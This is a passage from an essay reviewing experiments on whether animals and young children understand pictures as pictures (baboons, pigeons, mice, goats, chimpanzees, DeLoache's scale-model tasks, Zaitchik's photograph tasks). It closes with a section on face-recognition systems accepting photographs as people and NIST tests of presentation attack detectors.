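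Parron and colleagues also collected preliminary data on four gorillas and seven chimpanzees. Some of the gorillas ate the photographs, but none of the chimpanzees did. According to Hribar and colleagues, the chimpanzees preferred the real banana to the photograph and almost always chose the photograph of banana over the photograph of a pebble. The chimpanzees did better than the baboons, since they did not eat the paper even when they had no real banana to compare it with. But a chimpanzee could also behave this way if it saw the photograph as an inedible thing that looks like banana, and reached for it because reaching for banana had been right during training.

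### Pigeons and missing body parts

Animals might also respond to a picture only because it shares some simple feature with the object. To try to rule this out, the pigeon researchers Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber introduced the complementary information procedure in 2006. It tests animals on the part of an object that the training pictures leave out.

Grabner describes an experiment in which Aust and Huber trained pigeons to distinguish photographs of incomplete people from photographs without people. The people in one group's photographs had no hands, and those in the other group's had no heads. All the pigeons knew live humans well from seeing keepers and other people almost every day. After training, Aust and Huber showed them three new kinds of photograph: body parts of a kind that had appeared in training, body parts of the kind that had been missing, and patches of human skin of arbitrary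 shape and size.

The pigeons pecked at the missing parts about as much as at the parts they had seen in training, and significantly less at the patches. A pigeon that had learned to peck at anything with the colour and texture of skin should have pecked at the patches as often as at the missing parts. Since no training photograph had shown the missing parts, Aust and Huber concluded that the pigeons drew on what they knew about live people.

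In 2010, Aust and Huber compared pigeons that had extensive experience of people with pigeons that had never seen a human head. They again trained some birds of each kind on photographs of headless figures and others on photographs of handless figures. Only the birds that had never seen a head and had trained on headless figures showed no significant preference for the missing part over skin. Birds that had never seen a head but had trained on handless figures preferred hands to skin, presumably because they had seen real hands. This shows that the birds without experience of heads were not simply worse at the task.

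However, the groups were small. The group that showed no preference had five birds, and the group with the same training and normal experience had four. A test on five birds can easily miss a real preference, so we should not put too much weight on that group's result alone.

Aust and Huber also acknowledged a rival explanation. A pigeon may learn from live people that hands and heads go together, and then apply this association to shapes in photographs, without understanding that the photographs represent anything. Grabner places this ability at an "associative level", between recognising a shared feature and understanding that a picture stands for something. She uses the term "representational insight" for the associative level too, which makes the results sound stronger than they are. Aust and Huber found transfer that doesn't depend on an obvious shared feature.

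The procedure doesn't rule out confusion between photographs and real things either. A pigeon could mistake the photograph of a headless person for part of a real person, and later mistake the photograph of a head for a real head. Its experience of keepers would lead it to associate the two, and it would peck at the right photographs. To rule this out, the experimenters would also have to show that the pigeon treated photographs of people differently from real people.

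Grabner repeated the procedure with snails, which her pigeons had never encountered. If the earlier birds had relied on their experience of live people, her birds should treat missing snail parts and patches of snail skin alike. She trained eight pigeons, four with photographs of snails without shells and four with photographs of snails without heads. Two failed to learn to distinguish photographs with snails from those without in 100 sessions, and four learned to do so but didn't reliably apply the distinction to new photographs. The remaining two took the main test, and neither responded significantly differently to missing parts and skin.

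Grabner takes this as further, indirect support for Aust and Huber's conclusion, but the support is weak. One of the two birds pecked less than average at all three kinds of test photograph, including the snail parts she had seen in training. She also pecked somewhat more at missing heads than at skin (0.63 against 0.42, where 1 is the average rate), and a larger test might have confirmed this as a preference. People may also be easier than snails for a pigeon to pick out of a photograph.

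Frohnwieser describes a pilot study in which Stephan and colleagues trained 19 pigeons with small plastic figures of no biological significance, with holograms of the figures, or with photographs of them on a screen. The birds trained with figures or holograms passed a test on previously unseen parts, and the birds trained with photographs failed. Pigeons may learn less about objects from photographs, but the difference could instead come from the birds' experience outside training. The successful birds lived in an aviary where the figures were on display, whereas the others lived next door and could see them from only a few angles.

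### Transfer in both directions

In *Pigeons See Correspondence Between Objects and Their Pictures* (2006), Spetch and Friedman reported a more direct test of transfer. Pigeons learned to tell apart two solid objects of the same colour but different shapes. Some trained with the objects themselves and others with pictures of them. Both groups transferred what they had learned to the other format. Pigeons that had trained with 12 views of the objects did so even when the pictures showed only new angles.

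This rules out colour as the explanation, and the new angles make it unlikely that the pigeons were matching one fixed outline. It is much better evidence of transfer than the goldfish experiment with the turtle and the frog. But as with the budgerigar that learned from slides, transfer in both directions doesn't rule out confusion or the twins response.

Cabe's 1976 experiments tested whether pigeons transfer what they learn about objects to pictures, and whether they can tell the two apart. Cabe trained pigeons to choose one of two objects, then reversed the rewards, using either the same objects or pictures of them. If a pigeon connected the pictures with the objects, its earlier training should interfere with the reversed task. Bovet and Vauclair report that this interference occurred in three of four birds with photographs, four of four with silhouettes, and none of four with line drawings.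 Cabe also found that pigeons could learn fairly easily to tell the objects from their photographs.

Bovet and Vauclair conclude that the pigeons did not confuse objects with pictures. This conclusion seems hasty, because the baboons could also tell a banana from a photograph of one and still ate the photograph. The pigeons' later training shows that they could see the difference, but it does not show that they paid attention to it when they transferred what they had learned.

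Watanabe trained the pigeons described earlier, which learned to separate either food from non-food or real objects from photographs. According to Frohnwieser, Watanabe also found that a certain kind of brain damage made pigeons worse at separating food from non-food, with both real items and photographs, but didn't affect their ability to separate photographs from real items. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on different brain mechanisms. If so, a pigeon could have both without ever combining them into the thought that something is a photograph of food.

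### Mice that remember a photograph

Cohen, Cinalli and colleagues (2022), in *Mice recognize 3D objects from recalled 2D pictures, support for picture-object equivalence*, used a method that needs no rewards because mice tend to spend more time exploring new things. Each mouse first explored a box with two copies of the same photograph, for example of a toy monkey. A day later, it returned to find the real toy monkey and an object it had never seen in any form. If it spent more time with the unfamiliar object, it had presumably recognised the monkey from its photograph.

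Groups of about 8 to 11 mice showed this preference with several kinds of object. They also showed it after seeing the monkey only in profile or only as a silhouette. Cohen and colleagues also showed mice photographs of a chess piece, such as a white rook, and then offered them a black rook and a white bishop. The mice still spent more time with the bishop, so they had not simply remembered the colour. Eight mice that had seen only a scrambled photograph of the monkey showed no preference the next day.

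Mice that received a drug to silence part of the hippocampus just after seeing the photographs also showed no preference in a five-minute test. This result suggests the task depends on memory of the photograph, but doesn't show whether the mice remembered it as a photograph of something.

Cohen and colleagues recognised that their results would mean little if mice couldn't distinguish photographs from objects. They therefore let nine mice look at two toy monkeys, and a day later replaced one with a photograph of the toy. The mice looked at the photograph more than at the remaining toy, as if the photograph were new, so they probably didn't take the two for exactly the same thing.

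The mice showed transfer, and they told the photograph from the toy when they saw both. This is good evidence against independence and the simplest form of confusion, but it also fits the twins response very well. A mouse that remembers a flat monkey-like thing from yesterday and finds a solid one today needs only to register that the solid one is somewhat familiar. Cohen and colleagues also found that mice that had seen the familiar object in photographs spent more time with it than mice in an earlier study that had seen the object itself. They suggest that the mice shown photographs needed time to connect the object with the remembered picture. But the object may also have been partly new to them, since the photograph had shown only one side.

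The paper's title refers to equivalence, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far mice understand that an image depicts an object. They tested transfer only from pictures to objects. The mice also had less opportunity than the baboons to show that they confused pictures with objects, because nothing they saw was food and they had no reason to try to use what they saw.

### Goats and familiar faces

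A picture can also show an individual that the viewer knows. In *How do goats “read” 2D-images of familiar and unfamiliar conspecifics?*, Langbein, Moreno-Zambrano and Siebert (2023) tested 24 goats, 12 from group A and 12 from group B. Each goat saw sets of four photographs on a touchscreen, one of a goat from group A and three of goats from group B. Choosing the photograph of the group A goat earned a drink of water. That goat was a companion to the goats in group A and a stranger to those in group B.

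The goats showed no initial preference for their companions, and both groups learned at about the same speed, needing between 91 and 174 trials on average. Up to this point, they could have treated the photographs as patterns. But when a fourth set reversed the rule, making the goat from group B correct, both groups needed about 400 trials. Langbein and colleagues argue that the goats must have learned to choose by familiarity, because otherwise the new photographs should have been no harder than the earlier ones. This is reasonable, but no group saw the fourth set without the reversal, so its photographs may just have been harder to tell apart.

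In their 2025 experiment, Langbein and colleagues trained two new groups of 12 goats in the same way, on four sets without a reversal, and then mixed in photographs of goats that had not yet appeared on the screen. Five goats in group A but only one in group B chose the new photograph significantly more often than chance on its first appearances. Langbein and colleagues cite this result and group A's better performance on the last two training sets as "compelling evidence" of true image equivalence.

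The evidence is weaker than that. A difference of five goats to one, in groups of 12, would arise by chance fairly often (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.15). The goats had also already seen the three wrong photographs in each new set, and these had not earned them water during the six days of training for each set. A goat could therefore find the right answer by avoiding the photographs that had never earned it water, without recognising anybody. This shortcut would work in both groups, and both beat the 25% expected from guessing, averaging about 56% in group A and 42% in group B. The shortcut doesn't explain why group A did better, but that difference is the less certain part of the result.

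The goats never behaved as if the photographs were real goats. But independence would also explain this, and the experimenters did not compare how the goats responded to the photographs with how they responded to the actual goats pictured.

### Chimpanzees, screens and models

In the experiments with chimpanzees, the animal often has to use a picture rather than just recognise what is in it. In 1999, Kuhlmeier and colleagues showed two chimpanzees photographs indicating where a reward was hidden, then let them search for it. A photograph might show the piece of furniture that hid the reward, or the whole room with the hiding place marked. Hribar and colleagues report that the older chimpanzee reliably found the reward and the younger one did not.

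Other chimpanzees found rewards using a scale model of their enclosure. They did better when the hiding places in the model and the enclosure matched in colour and shape than when they could rely only on position. This suggests that much of their success came from matching objects that looked alike. The chimpanzees also searched an enclosure they knew well, whereas children in similar experiments have usually searched an unfamiliar room.

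A chimpanzee could use the photographs of furniture just by following the rule "go to the thing that looks like this." Position cues require more, because the chimpanzee has to map the layout of the model onto the layout of the enclosure. But even this mapping could be symmetrical, with the chimpanzee treating the model and the enclosure as two rooms where rewards turn up in corresponding places.

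Moving images give further evidence of functional correspondence. Bovet and Vauclair describe young chimpanzees that learned from a television screen where to find a hidden object in a familiar outdoor field. Baboons could do this too after limited experience. Two other chimpanzees, tested by Menzel and colleagues, used a mirror or live video to guide their own hands to food. They may have done this without knowing that the hand on the screen was an image of their own. That hand moved whenever they moved, so they could have learned to control it as people learn to control a cursor.

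Hribar and colleagues used imitation with a six-year-old chimpanzee called Alex, who had no previous experience of videos, photographs or drawings. They first trained him to copy what a person did in front of him. After 92 sessions over seven months, he could reliably copy 23 of 24 actions, and he copied 12 of 45 new ones. They then demonstrated three actions that he could already copy, such as touching the nose, live or in videos, photographs or drawings on a laptop. In the last two of eight training sessions, he correctly copied every live and video demonstration, 76% of those in photographs and 21% of those in drawings.

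Alex therefore connected people on a screen with his own actions, which is an impressive kind of transfer. But with only three actions to choose from, his result for drawings was no better than chance. These results also come from one animal, and he received rewards during the sessions, so he could have learned some of the connections between particular photographs and actions.

Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from Viki, a chimpanzee whom Keith and Catherine Hayes raised in their home in the mid-twentieth century. They reported that she recognised most of the pictures she saw, including black-and-white drawings, and didn't try to grab the objects they showed. When she pointed to a picture of a drink, she said "cup" and let the person with her go to the kitchen to fetch a drink.

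Viki told the picture from a drink without a real drink in front of her for comparison. She also used the picture to ask for a drink, and apparently expected it to come from somewhere other than the picture. We would expect this from someone who takes the picture to be of a drink, but she might just have learned that pointing at this page and saying "cup" got her a drink. Hribar and colleagues note that the Hayeses left few details of their methods, so Viki's behaviour is more useful for suggesting what experimenters could test than as proof.

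### Tests that experimenters rarely tried

The table compares the main experiments on our four tests. "Not tested" means the experiment was not designed to answer the question, so it doesn't count as a failure by the animal.

| Experiment | Telling apart | Transfer | Direction | Picture may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons, Parron and colleagues | Passed with both present, but many ate the photograph when it was the only banana on offer | Passed, through confusion | Not tested | Not tested |
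| Pigeons and body parts, Aust and Huber | Not tested | Passed, including parts missing from training | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pigeons and objects, Spetch and Friedman | Not tested | Passed in both directions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mice, Cohen and colleagues | Passed with both present | Passed from pictures to objects | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goats (2025), Langbein and colleagues | Not tested, though no goat appeared confused | Uncertain | Not tested | Not tested |
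| Chimpanzees searching with photographs, Kuhlmeier and colleagues | Only indirectly, since they searched the room and not the photograph | Passed by one of two | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chimpanzee copying actions, Hribar and colleagues | Not tested | Passed with video and mostly with photographs, but not with drawings | Not tested | Not tested |

Half of the table is empty partly because of how researchers have defined the problem. To test whether an animal recognises what a picture shows, it is natural to measure transfer and sensible to check, as a control, whether the animal can tell the picture from the object. Hribar and colleagues do discuss direction, arguing that a sign is more directly available to the viewer than what it stands for, but less important. But an animal can attend to a photograph to find food without treating it as a picture of anything, so even this asymmetry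 would be hard to identify from behaviour.

A difference in difficulty also doesn't show which of two things an animal takes to be a picture of the other. Grabner describes capuchin monkeys that matched objects with photographs better than they matched photographs with objects, probably because they had already become familiar with the objects in the first task but not in the second. Even if one kind of transfer were always easier, the same point would apply. People often find it easier to recognise a song from its tune than from its words, but neither is a picture of the other.

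In the experiment by Kuhlmeier and colleagues, the hiding places looked different, so a chimpanzee could find the right one by resemblance alone. A better test of direction would adapt the experiment with two identical banana slices. For instance, researchers could show a chimpanzee where food is hidden by using a photograph of one of two identical cupboards.

No experiment in the table showed an animal a picture that misrepresented its subject and then tested whether the animal attributed the mistake to the picture. Some animals do correct their own mistakes about pictures. Bovet and Vauclair describe rhesus monkeys that retreated from or threatened slides of other monkeys' faces, but soon stopped. These monkeys had been wrong about what was in front of them, and they might have discovered this without considering whether the faces on the slides were accurate.

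### What this means for human uniqueness

Jonas claimed that animals see only sameness or only otherness between a picture and its object, but the experiments make this hard to maintain. The chimpanzees tested by Parron and colleagues preferred a photograph of banana to a photograph of a pebble, preferred real banana to both, and ate neither photograph. The mice treated a toy as familiar because they had seen its photograph, but treated a photograph as new although they had seen the toy. A defender of Jonas could reply that he meant perceiving both in one act, and that the animals may have responded to sameness in one trial and otherness in the next. But that claim is much harder to test, and it no longer follows from the observation that animals either ignore pictures or mistake them for things.

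The experiments don't show that any animal takes an image as an image in the full sense. The twins response can explain nearly all the results that independence and confusion cannot. But the experiments also give little support to the claim that only humans can take an image as an image, because experimenters haven't run the tests that could distinguish the twins response from equivalence. If a group of people had done only what the mice or the pigeons did, we couldn't tell whether they understood pictures.

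Many of the animals had also seen very few pictures, and adults who grow up without pictures can have trouble with them too. It would be fairer to compare people with animals that have lived among pictures for years. Viki was one of these. Hribar and colleagues mention two others, the bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha, which could match pictures with lexigrams (the abstract shapes they had learned to use as words) in both directions, even when the pictures weren't very realistic. All three had some training in language, so their success is compatible with Schirra and Sachs-Hombach's view that using pictures and making assertions depend on each other. It could equally result from growing up around people who kept showing them pictures.

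## Picture and model experiments with young children

By the age of two, children can follow a spoken request, and some can say what a picture is of. Experimenters can therefore ask them directly about pictures, but must infer what younger babies and animals such as pigeons and mice understand from how they look and reach. The abilities that make up an understanding of pictures appear at quite different ages.

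### The first two years

Preissler and Carey (2004), in *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols for 18- and 24-Month-Old Children?*, review the early findings. Slater, Rose and Morison reported in 1984 that newborn babies can tell pictures from solid objects. By five months, babies can also transfer recognition between the two. Psychologists tested this by showing babies a face or an object until they lost interest, then showing them a picture. A picture of the same face or object did not revive their interest, but a picture of a different one did.

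Five-month-olds do about as well as the mice did with the toy monkey. But a few months later, babies behave rather like the baboons. Judy DeLoache and her colleagues gave nine-month-olds books with one small photograph on each page, and the babies reached for the photographs as if to pick up the things in them. Babies of the Beng, a West African people without a tradition of writing, did the same. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner saw his 16-month-old son try to step into a picture of a shoe. By about 19 months, children have stopped doing such things and tend to point at pictures instead.

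A baby who grasps at a photograph of a bottle may not be completely deceived, since touching an odd flat thing is a good way to find out what it is. Babies can see a difference between a bottle and a photograph of one from birth, but this baby evidently hasn't worked out what that difference means in practice.

### Words learned from pictures

When a parent points at a page and says "giraffe", a child could take the word to name either the coloured shape on the page or an animal. Preissler and Carey taught 20 two-year-olds the word "whisk" using only a small line drawing. Each child heard the word with the drawing at least five times and learned to pick the drawing out from others. The researchers then placed the drawing next to a real whisk and asked the child for a whisk.

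Eleven children chose only the real whisk, nine chose both the whisk and the drawing, and none chose only the drawing. If the children had only associated the word with the drawing, they should all have chosen the drawing, and perhaps the real whisk too because it looked similar.

Toddlers might prefer a new, solid object to a drawing they have seen many times. Preissler and Carey therefore taught the word "whisk" to 20 more children and also offered them the drawing alongside an unfamiliar part from a waste disposal unit. All 17 children who gave a clear answer chose the drawing as the whisk. Another 20 children learned a made-up word, "ziff", for the waste disposal part. When they saw the part next to a drawing of it, and the drawing was the new item, 17 chose both, three chose only the part, and none chose only the drawing. Only ten of the fifteen 18-month-olds who took the whisk test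 gave a clear answer. Six of them chose the real whisk alone and four chose both.

These experiments bear on direction more closely than any of the animal experiments. About half of the two-year-olds who learned "whisk" from a drawing passed over the drawing, while no child who learned "ziff" from an object passed over the object. If the children had treated the drawing and the whisk as merely alike, we would expect them to apply the word first to whichever one they had learned it with. One child held up the whisk and named it, then showed the drawing and said, "And this is a picture of a whisk!"

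Another possible explanation is that the children thought the drawing was a poor example of a whisk, as the baboons seem to have thought the photograph was a poor example of a banana. In the first experiment, children who could see both a spoon and a picture of one, and were asked for a spoon, often chose only the spoon but almost never only the picture. They may have done so because they knew the picture stood for a spoon, or because they had learned that people usually mean solid things when they ask for something.

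Other researchers later ran a similar test with picture books and found that many children, some only 15 months old, chose the real object. But when the object's colour differed from the picture's, children of 15, 18 and 24 months no longer chose it consistently. The basic result has therefore held, but toddlers may expect the real thing to look very much like its picture. They might reasonably have thought that colour was part of what the word meant, so the finding doesn't show that they can't imagine a picture with the wrong colour.

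Preissler and Carey also mention an experiment by Bloom and Markson, in which three- and four-year-olds made drawings and later named them according to what they had meant to draw. Adults who hadn't seen the children at work couldn't tell what the drawings showed, so the children can't have relied on resemblance alone. The experiment is close to a test in which a picture looks equally like two things but depicts only one. But a child could also succeed by remembering which name went with which drawing.

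### Finding a toy from a picture or a model

In *Early understanding of the representational function of pictures* (1994), DeLoache and Burns pointed to a place in a photograph of a room, such as under the couch, and told toddlers that a toy was there. The toddlers then searched the room itself. The 30-month-olds used the photograph to find the toy, but the 24-month-olds did not.

This failure is surprising if 18-month-olds already understand that a drawing of a whisk stands for whisks. Poor memory doesn't explain it, because the younger children passed other versions of the task that required them to remember just as much. Preissler and Carey suggest that a picture of a kind of thing may be easier to understand than a picture of a particular thing at a particular time. The drawing only has to show what whisks look like, whereas the child has to learn something from the photograph about the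 room as it is now and act on it. If Preissler and Carey are right, a two-year-old may know that pictures represent things without knowing that a picture can give new information about a current situation.

DeLoache is best known for a version with a scale model, described in *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models* (2000). The experimenter shows the child a furnished room and a small model of it, and holds each piece of miniature furniture against its full-size counterpart. The child then watches her hide a miniature toy dog in the model. She says that she will hide a larger dog in the same place in the room, and the child goes to look for it. Only the child's first search counts. Afterwards the child returns to the model to fetch the small dog, which shows whether he remembers where it was.

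Three-year-olds go straight to the right place on 75–90% of trials, but children only six months younger do so on 15–20%. The younger children usually find the small dog easily. Most of the studies DeLoache cites for this gap come from her own laboratory, but Dow and Pick also found it.

*Game Gives Clues to When Children Achieve Concept*, an early Los Angeles Times report on the work, says that children suddenly come to understand symbols of this kind between 30 and 36 months. DeLoache later gave a more cautious account. Three-year-olds do worse if the model looks less like the room, if the experimenter explains less, or if they have to wait before searching. Children aged two and a half do well with the model if they first succeed at an easier task of the same sort. So the age at which children pass depends a good deal on how the experimenter sets up the task.

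DeLoache's explanation is that a child who uses the model must think of it in two ways at once, as an object and as something that stands for the room. She calls this dual representation. It resembles Wollheim's twofoldness, but Wollheim was describing how a picture looks to a viewer, while DeLoache is describing how a child thinks about an object. According to DeLoache, the more interesting something is as an object, the harder it is for a young child to think about what it stands for. A model full of tiny furniture is a good toy, so children attend to it as a toy and not as a representation of the room.

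This theory predicts that photographs are easier to use than models, because a flat piece of paper is dull as an object. Otherwise, one would expect models to be easier, since solid objects usually help young children learn and remember more than pictures do. The theory also predicts that children will do better if the model becomes less attractive as an object and worse if it becomes more attractive. The table shows how often children searched in the right place first.

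| Source of information | Age | Right at first search |
|---|---|---|
| Scale model, standard task | 3 years | 75–90% |
| Scale model, standard task | 2½ years | 15–20% |
| Photographs or drawings | 2½ years | Nearly 80% |
| Four pieces of miniature furniture | 2½ years | 16% |
| Scale model behind a window | 2½ years | 54%, and 48% in a second experiment |
| Scale model, after playing with it | 3 years | 44% |

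DeLoache used a set of four pieces of furniture to check whether photographs are easier than a model just because they show fewer things. Eight children did as badly with this set as children usually do with the whole model.

For the window experiments, DeLoache put the model behind clear plastic in a puppet theatre, where the children could see but not touch it. An assistant pointed to a piece of furniture in the model while the experimenter said that this was where the dog was hiding in the room. The 12 children in the first experiment searched correctly 54% of the time, compared with 28% for eight children from an earlier study who had been free to handle the model. Seven of the 12 were right on at least three of four trials, and four were never right. In the second experiment, she tested a new comparison group of 12 at the same time, and the difference was larger (48% against 13%).

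Pointing at the furniture may be clearer than hiding a small dog behind it, and this could have helped the children in the window groups. But in one of DeLoache's earlier experiments, when children of this age could reach the model, they did no better with pointing than with hiding. Alternatively, the window may have helped children who lacked self-control. Children of two and a half often search again where they found the toy last time, as if they couldn't stop themselves. Researchers who tested this explanation concluded that poor self-control contributes very little to the difficulty.

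The last row of the table comes from 12 three-year-olds who played with the model for five to ten minutes before the task. They did much worse than 16 children from an earlier study who hadn't played with it and were right 75% of the time. But the 12 children found the small dog in the model on 98% of trials, so they hadn't lost interest or forgotten where it was. The groups in all these experiments were small, and two of the comparisons relied on children from earlier studies. Still, it is hard to think of another theory that would have predicted that playing with the model makes it less useful.

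### The shrinking room

DeLoache, Miller and Rosengren (1997), in *The Credible Shrinking Room*, tested dual representation by removing the need for it. They told two-and-a-half-year-olds that a machine could shrink things. Macmillan's *Nonlinguistic Symbols and Development* explains that the machine was an oscilloscope with many dials and lights. IntroPsych's *Higher Cognitive Abilities* describes how the experimenters convinced the children. They left a troll doll beside the machine, took the child next door to listen to the sounds of shrinking, then brought the child back to see a tiny troll in its place.

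The child then watched an experimenter hide a doll in a large, tent-like room. They both left while the machine ran, and when they came back, the model stood where the room had been. Children at an age when they normally fail the task found the doll in the model.

In both versions, the child has to remember a hiding place and match a large piece of furniture with a small one. If children of this age usually failed because they couldn't do one of these things, they should have failed here too. The important difference is that these children thought the model was the room, whereas in the standard task it stands for the room.

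In terms of our earlier distinctions, the experimenters helped the children by getting them to confuse the model with the room, so the children didn't need to work out any relation between the two.

The shrinking room experiment supports the view that younger children have trouble with the relation between model and room, but it doesn't show that older children understand this relation as representation. The standard task has two rooms and two dogs, while the shrinking room task has, as far as the child knows, only one of each. Like the chimpanzees that used a model of their enclosure, a three-year-old might pass the standard task by thinking of the two rooms as twins, one for a small dog and one for a big dog, in which an adult always hides both dogs in the same place. The instructions somewhat encourage this by calling the model Little Snoopy's room. DeLoache and Sharon note that some children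 do the task in reverse, watching the experimenter hide the large dog and then searching the model, and that they do equally well. Children who thought of the rooms as twins would do equally well too.

The tasks with photographs are better in this respect. The experimenter points to a place in the photograph and says that the dog is hiding in that place in the room. Only one dog is hiding, so the child has to use the photograph as information about the room. But the child could still treat the photograph as a lookalike that an adult uses to give hints, and none of these tasks includes a photograph that indicates the wrong place.

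### Photographs that are out of date

Deborah Zaitchik studied what children think when a photograph no longer matches what they can see. She described her experiments in her doctoral thesis, *On the preschooler's problem with the false belief task* (1989), and in an article published in 1990.

Zaitchik based her photograph task on a well-known test of whether children understand that people can have false beliefs. In her version, a puppet leaves his marbles on his bed, and his mother moves them to a toybox while he is away. Most four-year-olds say that the puppet thinks the marbles are on the bed, but most younger three-year-olds say that he thinks they are in the toybox. In the photograph task, a puppet takes a Polaroid picture of a rubber duck on a bed, and another puppet then puts the duck back in the bath. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks where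 the duck is in the picture.

In the first experiment, three-year-olds were right 46% of the time, four-year-olds 67% and five-year-olds 82%. Guessing would give 50%, but most of the younger children weren't guessing, because they tended to be right both times or wrong both times. In two more experiments, one puppet took another's place on a mat after the photograph was taken. Three-year-olds were right about who was in the picture only 25% and 19% of the time, and usually named the puppet now on the mat.

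Memory wasn't the main problem. Zaitchik asked 27 four-year-olds where the object had been when the puppet took the picture, and 26 remembered. These 26 still did no better on the photograph question than another group that hadn't been asked to recall the location. She also built a device with a similar sequence of steps but no picture. The child put one toy into a tube and pulled out a rod so that the toy dropped, then put in a second toy, which stayed at the top. Three-year-olds correctly said where each toy was 70% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%.

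Zaitchik concluded that young children know how a photograph gets its content but assume that photographs are true, so they go by what they can see when it conflicts with what the photograph would have to show. If this is right, the task would be a good way to find out when children accept that a picture may be wrong.

Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, repeated the experiment with a doll that changed her dress and found similar success rates. But they objected to Zaitchik's interpretation because "the photograph is not false but only outdated". This seems right. If someone photographs a yellow slice of banana and the slice later turns brown, the photograph still correctly shows how the slice looked at the time. The puppet's belief about his marbles is different because it is about where they are now. A child who passes Zaitchik's task knows that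 a photograph stays the same when its subject changes, but may never have considered that a photograph could be wrong.

Perner and colleagues also found that children who passed the photograph task were not especially likely to pass the false-belief task. The correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that the same children passed both. In another experiment, they asked some of the questions while making sure the child looked at the back of the photograph. This raised the share of correct answers from about 35% to 67%. Having the child look at the person with the false belief hardly helped. Lewis and Freeman found a similar improvement, from 41% to 71%, when they took a second photograph after the change.

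These results suggest that many children who failed had misunderstood the question. The picture and the room each contain a mat, and a three-year-old may lose track of which one the experimenter means. Scientific American's *Mindful of Symbols* reports that many children under four think popcorn will fall out of a picture of a bowl if someone turns the picture upside down. These children may also have misunderstood the question, taking it to be about a real bowl.

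One of Perner's experiments also compared a picture with a lookalike. A doll called Curly had a shape, such as a bicycle, printed on his T-shirt. The experimenter either drew a picture of Curly in his T-shirt or printed the same shape on the T-shirt of his friend Blondy, and then changed the shape on Curly's T-shirt. Seventeen children, most of them about three, were right about Blondy's T-shirt 94% of the time but right about the picture only 53% of the time. They found it easier to keep track of a lookalike than of a picture, but the wording of the question may have caused much of the difference, because they were right about the picture 94% of the time when they were looking at its back. The children also came from a nursery that selected for ability.

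Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, propose a direction sign as a better counterpart to a false belief. If a sign points to one place and the object is in another, the sign is wrong about where the object is now. They report that children's success with false signs is closely related to their success with false beliefs. Children with autism had failed false-belief tasks but passed Zaitchik's photograph task, and many researchers took this to mean that these children have a special difficulty with minds. According to Perner and Leekam, they also have trouble with misleading signals, which don't have minds.

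Some evidence points the other way. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients false-belief and photograph tasks and found very similar patterns of success and failure on the two. Brain damage might impair both abilities because each requires people to keep two versions of a situation in mind. This would explain the similarity without implying that an outdated photograph is false.

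A direction sign can be wrong, but it isn't a picture, because it doesn't look like what it tells us about. In an experiment that Zaitchik discusses, O'Connor, Beilin and Kose used pictures that really were wrong. They showed children a photograph or a drawing of an impossible result of pouring liquid from one container to another. Six-year-olds were more likely to accept the impossible result in a photograph than in a drawing. They apparently thought a drawing could more easily be wrong, perhaps because they knew a person can draw something that never happened.

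## Deployed vision systems that took a picture for the thing

Some machines have made much the same mistake as the baboons that ate photographs of banana. Face recognition systems have accepted a photograph of a person as the person, and cars have braked for images of pedestrians projected onto the road. Most of the evidence comes from deliberate tests of commercial products, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. But it shows that a system can recognise what a picture shows without detecting that it is a picture.

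### Faces on paper and on screens

When someone opens a bank account online, the bank's software typically compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. A neural network encodes each image as an embedding, and the software accepts the customer if the two embeddings are similar enough. Engineers want the similarity to stay high when the lighting, the camera or the customer's expression changes. A network that ignores such differences is likely to also ignore much of what distinguishes a face from a good photograph of it. If a stranger holds the customer's photograph up to the camera, the software may therefore accept the stranger as the customer.

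The usual fix is to add a second classifier that decides whether the camera is facing a live person or something made to look like one. The industry calls these classifiers presentation attack detectors. A "presentation attack" is an attempt to deceive the system with a photograph, a screen or a mask. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested many of these detectors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. The detector scores each image by how likely it is to show an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the person, even if the face matches.

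Passive detectors examine an image or video the camera has already taken. Active detectors prompt the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. They rely on what Jonas called neutralisation, since a face in a photograph can't turn when prompted.

Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, notes that systems for estimating people's age from their faces also usually require a presentation attack detector in practice. Without one, an age estimator shown a photograph of a 40-year-old would presumably give an age of about 40, even if a child was holding it.

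### How often the detectors fail

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive detectors from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 images of real faces. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but wrongly flags more real faces. To compare the detectors, they set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the real faces, then measured the share of attacks it missed.

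In 1,417 of the images, someone was holding up a printed photograph or a tablet that displayed one. Four detectors missed none of these. But the edges of the paper or tablet and the person's hands were usually visible. When Ngan and colleagues used closer views without edges or hands, error rates rose for all the detectors. The table gives results for one detector from each of five developers.

| Developer | Pictures missed, edges and hands usually visible | Pictures missed, edges and hands out of view |
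|---|---|---|
| ID R&D | 0% | 0.5% |
| Idemia | 0% | 2.8% |
| Alice Biometrics | 0% | Not among the ten best, which missed up to 6% |
| Kakao Brain | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| iProov | 0.3% | 4% |

These detectors received only image files and had to tell a photograph of a face from a photograph of a photograph of a face, so they had to infer the presence of paper or a screen from the traces it left. The best detector still missed only one picture in 200 when the edges of the paper or screen were out of view, so it must have used something else, perhaps the texture of the print or the glow of the screen. Others evidently depended more on the surroundings. A detector that relies on a thumb at the edge of a sheet has learned something about how people hold photographs, which is much less than knowing what a photograph is.

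The results also varied with the type of attack. The Alice Biometrics detector missed 1% of flexible silicone masks but 56% of another type of attack, and even the best detector missed 13% of that type. NIST did not name the type, so we can't say whether a person would have done better. But the variation suggests that the detectors had learned signs of particular attacks rather than a general difference between a face and an imitation of one.

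The detectors learn to pick out whatever the system's owner wants to reject, which includes photographs but isn't limited to pictures. Some detectors had separate functions for impersonation, where someone pretends to be another person, and evasion, where someone tries not to be recognised. Kakao Brain's detector missed 0.1% of the photographs and screens when checking for impersonation and 1.8% when checking for evasion. The evasion attacks also included ordinary protective face masks, which are not pictures of anything.

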